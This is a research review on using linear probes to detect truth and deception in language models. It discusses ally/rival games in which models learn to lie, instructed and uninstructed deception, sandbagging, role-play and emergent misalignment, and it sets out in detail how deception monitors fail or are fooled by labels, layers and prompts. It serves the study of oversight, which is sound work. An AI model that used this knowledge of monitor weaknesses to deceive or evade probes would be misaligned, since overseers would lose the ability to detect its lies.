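A probe trained only on ally rounds is the same probe whether its labels are called truth or action. To see how it scores under each reading, take two rival rounds, one with a secret bit of 1 and one with a secret bit of 0. A truth probe should give the first a higher score. A prescribed-answer probe should give the second a higher score, because the model is supposed to report the opposite bit. Whatever the scores are, the probe ranks this pair correctly under exactly one of the two readings, and a tie counts as half under each. The same is true of every such pair, so

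AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe that had learned only the prescribed answer would also score very low for truth, so a very low score does not show that the model has hidden or erased the truth. Jayabahu confirmed that the two AUROCs sum to 1, within rounding error, in 751 combinations of model setup and layer. This only checks the code, since the labels guarantee that sum whatever the model does.

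The match between the truth and the prescribed answer does not predict which of the two a given probe will detect. The labels also cannot separate the prescribed answer from the model's actual answer when the model always answers as prescribed, because those two then match as well.

### Training on both roles

Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma 2 9B by rewarding it for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model learned to answer falsely in every rival round. Across three separately trained copies of the model, final-layer probes trained only on ally rounds had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth in rival rounds. Probes trained on both roles, with truth labels throughout, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

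| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, told to deceive rivals | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

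The last two models were also trained by reward but learned a cruder strategy of telling every rival the same bit. Because the secret bit is random, that answer is false about half the time. Probes trained on allies still mostly tracked truth in these models. This may be because the models never computed the opposite of the secret bit, so their activations contained no prescribed answer for a probe to detect.

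Training on both roles is a crossed design, like adding negated statements to affirmative ones, but with role in place of polarity. In four of the models trained by reward, the resulting probe's direction had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59 with the ally-only probe's direction at the final layer, so the new probe is not the ally-only probe with its sign reversed. It also cannot be a weighted sum of role and prescribed answer, because truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum can reproduce this exclusive-or.

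Jayabahu did not compare the probes at equal training set sizes. The probes trained on both roles had about 700 examples, and the ally-only probes had about 350. Doubling the ally rounds would not have separated the two labels, so size alone is unlikely to explain the jump from 0.006 to 1.000, though it may have contributed. The larger set also included labeled examples of deception, which may not be available to someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

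### A copy of the prompt, or something the model worked out?

The secret bit appears in the prompt, so a probe that recovers it perfectly may just be reading a copy that the model carried forward. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the result and tests for it with a version in which the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer items than Q (or, in other rounds, more).

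When Gemma 2 9B was told to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both roles did no better than chance up to layer 16 of 42 but reached 1.000 by layer 24. By contrast, a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. This delay is good evidence that the probe was not copying a word from the prompt. The probe was also not doing the comparison itself from information the model had stored, because at layers 8 and 16 other probes could perfectly identify which queue was larger and which way the rule ran, but the answer was still unreadable.

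This version doesn't fully reproduce the main result, because the model deceived rivals in only 55% of rounds and gave allies the right answer in 73%. Three attempts to train a model on the inferred bit using rewards failed.

A probe's ability to read a bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model told to deceive, in rival rounds where the secret bit was 1. As the strength of the addition varied, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-only direction, but only from 37% to 52% with the direction trained on both roles. The direction from the probe that detected truth better had less effect on the output, which counts against treating it as a belief under Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. The test is rough, though, because the truthful answer was "1" in every round, and adding the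 direction may just favor that answer.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or stages of training have to decide whether to train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 15 wordings of the instruction for dealing with rivals, ranging from a hint that it might withhold the bit to an order to always lie. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally rounds under one wording and froze it, then trained a new ally-only probe under each of the other 14 and compared it with the frozen one on the same rival rounds.

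The frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted scores alone would suggest that some instructions reversed the model's representation of truth. But under the most forceful instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same activations, so the whole difference came from the probes. Both had been perfectly accurate on held-out ally rounds. The refitted scores didn't follow the model's behavior either. Two instructions that each led it to deceive rivals 80% of the time gave refitted AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

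A frozen probe can mislead as well. Jayabahu trained probes on both roles with the stated bit, then tested them on the inferred bit, where AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the information was present but the old direction did not capture it. Jayabahu recommends reporting scores from both frozen and refitted probes before concluding that a representation has changed.

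### Middle layers and late layers

The two studies seem to conflict mostly because they probe the model at different layers. Mallen and colleagues found that late-layer probes generalized worse and sometimes followed the model's output, so they chose the earliest layer at which a probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing in the training contexts. This rule needs no examples from Bob. The lowest scores that Jayabahu reports come from the final layer.

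Both patterns appear within a single model. In the Gemma copies trained by reward, ally-only probes still tracked truth at layer 16. In one copy, the AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27 and 0 from layer 29 to the end. In Mallen and colleagues' models, probes could still find the truth in late layers if the labels allowed it. Final-layer probes trained on correct answers in Bob's contexts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. So neither study found that the truth had disappeared. In late layers, where a model is preparing its next word, the answer it is about to give becomes easier to find, and ally-only labels don't train a probe to distinguish that answer from the truth.

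A third study of how context affects truth directions fits this account. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models write completions that supported or opposed a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before the false completion from the activation before the true one, then measured the angle between the differences with and without the passage. The angle was nearly 90 degrees in early layers and much smaller in the middle ones. In three models, it widened again in late layers when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. But both differences also reflect whether the model was told to support or oppose the statement, so some of the similarity in the middle layers may come from the instruction rather than truth.

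Reading a middle layer still isn't reliable. In one Llama model trained by reward, the ally-only probe was perfect only at layers 10 to 13 of 32. When the model had to infer the bit, there may have been no suitable layer. In one run with Gemma, the ally-only probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer Jayabahu sampled. When the model takes half its layers to work out the truth, few layers remain before the prescribed answer takes over. But the sampled layers were up to eight apart, so Jayabahu could have missed a narrow range of good layers.

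Problems can also appear late in training, so checking a probe halfway through may miss them. In three runs where Llama 3.1 8B learned to deceive, the final-layer probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was deceiving rivals at least 90% of the time, then dropped to near zero.

Another option is to detect only whether an example is unusual. Mallen and colleagues combined the scores from every layer and measured how far each new example lay from the pattern on Alice's easy questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The method doesn't identify which answer is true, and some of its success may come from the name "Bob", which would change the activations even if the answers were the same.

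### True in the world or true given the text

The expected answer can also come from the surrounding text. If every passage in the training data is accurate, labeling statements by whether they are true gives the same labels as labeling them by whether the passage supports them.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a premise affects a probe's score for the statement that follows it. One prompt contains the question of whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June, and the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere, where December is winter. This is followed by a statement calling one of the two answers correct or incorrect. The researchers compared the probe's scores for such statements with its scores when the premise was missing, unrelated or replaced by a string of random characters.

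In Llama 2 7B, a labeled probe trained without premises responded to relevant ones. Its average score was 0.50 for an answer alone, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting premises. But random characters moved the score 1.04 times as far as relevant premises did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as far. These ratios ignore direction, so the irrelevant text may have pushed some scores up and others down.

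Including accurate premises in the training data made the probe more selective. Supported answers then averaged 0.92 and contradicted ones 0.10, while random characters had about half the effect of a relevant premise. But the original probe was only part of the problem, because the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" were just as sensitive to irrelevant text, with ratios of 0.96 and 0.90. A probe that accurately tracked the model's judgment would also be sensitive to irrelevant text.

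At every layer where probes on the 7-billion-parameter model did better than chance on these science questions, the premises affected the probes' scores. The model also seems to use the directions these probes found. When Schouten and colleagues pushed the representation of a premise toward "false" in the 13-billion-parameter version, the scores of answers that depended on it fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the scores of answers it contradicted rose.

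To learn what a model treats as true regardless of the text, a researcher would need training passages that are sometimes false. Such passages may matter more for chat models. In the later layers of the open model OLMo 7B, instruction tuning made probe scores depend more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such tuning leads a model to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

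### Opposite day

How well the crossed design works depends on the contexts it includes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* describes a direction trained to separate factual from non-factual "Yes" and "No" answers in Gemma 3 27B. When the prompt announced that it was opposite day and gave two examples, false answers scored higher than true ones along this direction. The model was following the instruction, and its accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%.

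The researchers then added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, as Jayabahu added rival rounds. This made the direction consistent across both kinds of prompt. But it reversed again on questions about chakras after a long conversation in which the model had praised their spiritual power and finally called itself a god. Scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions had fallen from 78% to zero.

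Opposite day changes the expected answer to every question, while a role changes it only for some. Training on opposite-day examples taught the probe to ignore a reversal of every answer, but in the rest of the training data the true answer was still the one the character would give. Reading a different layer did not help, because the reversal appeared as soon as factual answers became readable, about a third of the way through the model, and lasted to the end.

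The researchers favor role-play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores switched back and forth as the speaker changed. An explicitly fictional story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the scores.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a related test on Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true or false statements follow. A true statement counts as the lie because it breaks the user's expectation. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.55. A pure truth probe would have scored near 0 and a pure expectation probe near 1, so these probes followed neither consistently.

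A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary ones. It had mostly learned to give false statements high scores, in line with its labels, rather than to detect what the user expected. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. It cannot have been tracking truth alone, because true statements were labeled as lies in one dataset and as truths in the others, but the paper presents the result as evidence of a general truth direction.

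### Role-play and belief

If probes follow the role a model plays, their scores should also change when the model imitates someone with outdated beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin. They compared false statements the character would have believed ("The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They trained their probes on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements and scaled the scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

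When prompted to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B answered in character every time judges asked who it was, but the probe scores changed little. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended those beliefs only 14% of the time when a user asked "Are you sure?" A more thorough method trained the model on a written account of the character's values and on its own descriptions of itself in that role. This raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time.

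The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model broadly malicious. Scores for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play mostly changes what a model says, while emergent misalignment also changes what it represents as true. The two cases used different statements, though, and praise for a dictator is partly a moral claim, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

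Frozen and refitted probes gave largely similar results. Sturgeon and colleagues used refitted probes for models whose weights had changed, but the frozen probe showed equal or larger shifts under emergent misalignment. After the more thorough character training, both probes scored the character's false beliefs as more true than before. Only the refitted probe scored modern truths as less true, so that result is less certain.

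Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief. Their figures give some reason for concern. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, which had added only 0.05, so they must have started near 0.38, well above the average false statement. Old scientific errors sound plausible and appear in many books, so a probe for likely text would probably also score them above other false statements. But the scores did have some connection to behavior, since the model defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

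These results seem to contradict the chakra conversation, where playing a role reversed the probe. The labels and the reading position may explain the difference. The Gemma probe was trained on "Yes" and "No" replies to a user's question, so it always read the model at a point where the role called for a particular answer. Sturgeon and colleagues' probes were trained on bare statements, which nobody had asked the model to affirm or deny, and mostly read statements made by the user. But moving the statements into the model's own turn didn't change their results much, so the long conversation or the choice of model may matter more.

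The layer also mattered, but in the opposite direction from the earlier studies. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on plain text performed at chance on chat-formatted statements at layers 24 to 30, but reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of 80. Even if a probe at a middle layer avoids detecting the prescribed answer, that layer may work poorly when the probe is trained on one format and tested on another.

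## Labels taken from instructions to be honest or to deceive

Researchers can use an instruction as the label by telling a model to be honest or dishonest and training a probe to detect which instruction it received. In the role-play experiments, by contrast, the instruction to play a character was not supposed to affect the truth probe's output. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of this method that later work builds on.

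They targeted honesty rather than truth. An honest model states only what it believes. If it sincerely repeats a misconception, it is still honest but not truthful, because it has made a false statement. A probe that detected honesty would therefore be useful even on questions that nobody can answer.

### One statement under two instructions

Zou and colleagues took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and inserted each one as the model's reply to two prompts. One prompt asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "dishonest". They subtracted the statement's activations under one prompt from its activations under the other, token by token, and used the top principal component of the differences as the probe's direction. On held-out examples, the probe identified which instruction the model had been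 given with over 90% accuracy.

Both copies contain the same statement, so the subtraction removes its subject, its length and its truth. It removes nothing that the instruction changes. Let e be +1 for the honest instruction and −1 for the dishonest one, and suppose the activation is

h = c + e·(a + r + v)

where c is the content of the statement, a the effect of the instruction's words, r the effect of the role, and v the effect of an intention to be honest or to deceive, if the model forms one. The difference between the copies is then 2(a + r + v) for every statement.

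Centering doesn't remove truth from contrast pairs built from opposite answers, because the effect of truth changes sign from one question to the next. In pairs built from instructions to be honest or to deceive, the words, the role and the intention each have the same effect in every pair, so centering would remove all three, and adding more statements can't separate them.

When a model writes its own replies, the instruction label may also differ from what the model does. Jayabahu calculates how often a deceptive instruction coincides with an actual lie, assuming equal numbers of both instructions and counting only cases where the deceptive one calls for a lie:

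agreement = ½[(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

In the ally and rival game, Llama 3.1 8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8% of the time when instructed to deceive. With equal numbers of each instruction, the agreement between the instruction label and whether the model lied is ½(0.882 + 0.688) = 0.785, so more than a fifth of the labels would be wrong as labels for lying. If the model always obeyed, the agreement would be 1, and the instruction would be perfectly aliased with lying. When the same statements are inserted after both instructions, they are false equally often under each, so the agreement is exactly 0.5 and the label contains no information about whether a statement is false.

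### Deception that nobody asked for

A probe that recognized only the words "honest" and "dishonest" would be useless when nobody tells the model to deceive. Zou and colleagues therefore tested theirs on a scenario in which a student has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and must report a bad grade. Under extra pressure to avoid the bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the probe's dishonesty scores rose. The scores were also high where the model explained that a B+ was not "too high that it would raise suspicion". There the model was openly discussing a lie, so the probe was responding to the topic of lying as well as to lies.

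*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) kept the paired instructions but trained a logistic regression on the individual tokens of each statement, leaving out the last five. A probe applied to only "The blue whale is the" has to rely on the effect of the instruction, because the word that will make the statement true or false hasn't appeared yet.

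On Llama 3.3 70B, this probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The tests included sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation) and concealing insider trading. When the researchers set the cutoff so that the probe flagged 1% of responses in unrelated chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

The 1% figure is little help in estimating how often the probe flags honest responses from a model that had a reason to lie, which is where false alarms matter most. A probe that detected whether a scenario involves deception would rarely flag ordinary chat, but it could flag those responses. In a passage that Jayabahu quotes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probe partly depends on whether the scenario is "deception related". *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that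 the probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that in later work such probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

If a probe detects only the kind of scenario, it should fail when every scenario gives the model a reason to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 70B, using another model to judge whether each reply was honest. The best probe trained on instruction labels distinguished honest from deceptive uninstructed replies with an AUROC of 0.918. Differences between scenarios probably explain little of this, because even a probe trained on uninstructed deception reached only 0.604 at the end of the prompt, before the model had replied.

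This transfer is good evidence that instruction labels capture something about deception beyond the instruction, though it comes from one model. Probes trained on uninstructed deception transferred even better to instructed deception, reaching 0.999. However, instruction labels were poor for identifying the kind of deception. A classifier trained to distinguish three kinds of instructed reply recognized 99.5% of the honest uninstructed replies but only 39% of omissions and 16% of fabrications.

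Luikham also computed a direction from the instructed prompts and added it to the model's activations on uninstructed ones. This raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. The result shows that the direction affects behavior, but not that it represents an intention, because adding it may simply have the same effect as instructing the model to lie.

### The choice of instructions

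If the label records an instruction, the wording of that instruction should matter a great deal. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the training statements, the layer and the tokens they read. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on a larger model:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
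|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend partly on how widely each factor varied. The researchers wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and many more that expressed honesty and dishonesty in different ways. But the training statements also varied, and included comparisons, negations and chains of inference.

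No single instruction pair worked well on every dataset. With the default pair, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, the average AUROC on Gemma across ten deception datasets was 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on held-out examples, raised the average by only 0.032. Picking the best deception type for each dataset afterward raised it by 0.108, to 0.797.

That larger gain is an optimistic estimate because the researchers chose the probes using the same data on which they measured them. When they split a dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Some of the benefit of matching a probe to a type of deception therefore seems real.

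The default pair also reached only 0.518 on sandbagging, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported more than 0.96 with Llama 3.3 70B. Much of the difference may come from the model, since Gemma 2 9B is far smaller and wrote its own test responses.

### Intent or instruction?

Natarajan and colleagues infer from the variance analysis that their probes detect the intent to deceive. They argue that changing the instruction from "white lie" to "concealment" changes the kind of deception intended, while changing the statements changes only the content.

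A probe that relied only on the instruction would produce the same pattern, because what it learned to detect would change with the instruction but not with the statements. One of the twelve training sets contained no statements, only the tokens that mark the structure of the chat. The small effect of the training data therefore shows that the probes learn mainly from the prompt, but it doesn't show what they learn from it.

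Another of their experiments has the same limitation. They generated a test set for each of the 16 types of deception, and the matching probe outperformed the default probe on 12 of the 16 sets. But they produced the deceptive examples by instructing the model to deceive, using different wording from the training prompts. The result shows that the probes recognize more than particular words, but the instruction still predicted the label.

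A better test keeps the instruction the same and varies whether the model lies. Jayabahu did this with Gemma 2 9B, using five wordings of the honest and deceptive instructions. Probes trained on four wordings distinguished honest from deceptive instructions in the fifth with an AUROC of at least 0.974 at layers 24 and 32, so the probes at those layers had learned more than particular words.

Those probes did not consistently detect lying. Under the deceptive instruction, the model lied to most rivals but told some the truth, and a lie detector should give the lies higher scores. With one wording held out, the final-layer probe distinguished lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.607. With another held out, the AUROC was 0.080, so the probe almost always scored the truthful answers as more deceptive. Only these two wordings produced enough lies and truthful answers for a comparison.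 The probes also used activations from just before the model answered, so the result may not apply to probes that use activations from the response itself.

In a separate check, Jayabahu inserted replies that said nothing about the secret bit, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989, which fell to between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the rounds and the wordings were new. A probe can therefore score highly at detecting the instruction even when no reply is a lie.

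### Lies and true answers after the same prompt

von Klinski and colleagues tested probes that do read the response. They rebuilt both instruction-trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and measured how well each ranked true answers above false ones. The model had given the true answers as an ordinary assistant and the false ones while playing a character, such as a flat-earther. The researchers then changed which prompt came before the answers:

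| Prompt before the answers | Principal component (Zou and colleagues) | Logistic regression (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant for true answers, character for false ones | 0.921 | 0.862 |
| Character for both | 0.824 | 0.438 |
| Assistant for both | 0.602 | 0.819 |
| Formatting rule that only the false answer follows | 0.069 | 0.170 |

In the first row, a probe can succeed by distinguishing the prompts. When both answers followed the character prompt, the logistic probe scored below chance, as it might if it had mostly been detecting the prompt. But it scored 0.819 when both answers followed the assistant prompt, so it must also have detected something in the answers.

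The probe may have detected whether an answer did what the prompt called for. A true answer does so when the model is asked to play an ordinary assistant, but not when it is asked to play a flat-earther. The last row shows a direct test of this idea on different questions. The prompt asks for a number in square brackets, and the two choices are a correct answer in parentheses, "(13)", and a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". Both probes nearly always scored the wrong answer as more honest.

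The training data could teach a probe this confusion. A true statement follows the instruction to be honest and breaks the instruction to be dishonest, so the label "honest" also means "did as instructed". Leaving out the last tokens of each statement should weaken this cue. Instruction labels may not be the only cause, because a probe trained on plain true and false statements scored 0.070 on the same formatting test.

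The same confusion would explain a false alarm that Natarajan and colleagues describe. A model instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation gave a truthful answer to a question about software problems in the 737 MAX, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe's AUROC was 0.374 on the dataset that included such cases. The researchers suggest the probe may score truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions to either state or contradict the facts scored the Boeing answer as honest.

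The two instruction-trained probes failed under different conditions on Llama, and the pattern of failures was different on Gemma 3 27B. When both answers followed the character prompt on Gemma, the principal-component probe's score fell from 0.982 to 0.201 and the logistic probe's from 0.947 to 0.613. The instruction label alone does not determine which of these properties a probe detects.

### From role-play to multiple choice

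Deception probes can also give deceptive answers lower deception scores than honest ones when the task format changes. In a 2026 transfer test on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on role-play dialogues usually did this on sandbagging answers in all five models, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Correcting the sign would have required labeled sandbagging examples.

The role-play dialogues were free-form, while the sandbagging answers were multiple choice, so the probes may have learned features of the format. Probes trained on sandbagging itself scored at least 0.99 even in the smallest model, which also suggests that surface features revealed the label.

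The test provides less evidence about intent, because Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses and the smaller models only read them. The probes could not have been detecting a small model's own intention to deceive. The labels also came from grading the responses, not from instructions. The reversal is therefore a reason for caution about deception probes in general, but it does not contradict the result that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues obtained on the larger model.

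### From an honesty score to a belief

A perfect honesty probe would show only whether a model's answer matches what the model believes. A researcher would still have to infer the belief from the answer. If a model answers "Yes" to a yes/no question and the probe detects a lie, the model believes the answer is "No". If the question is open-ended, a detected lie rules out only the answer the model gave. A model that deceives by omission may believe everything it says, so detecting the deception would not reveal what it left out.

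A high deception score is a reason to think that the model believes the opposite of what it said only if the probe responds to lying itself. Luikham's results suggest that instruction labels can produce such a probe in some settings, but the tests with a fixed prompt show that they often produce one that responds to the prompt or the expected answer instead.

Inferring a model's beliefs from a probe's flags is even harder when lies are rare. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and lies on 10. A probe that catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers would flag about 9.5 lies and 9.9 honest answers. A researcher who reversed every flagged answer would get the model's belief wrong slightly more often than right. The 1% false-alarm rate also comes from unrelated chat, not from situations that tempt a model to lie.
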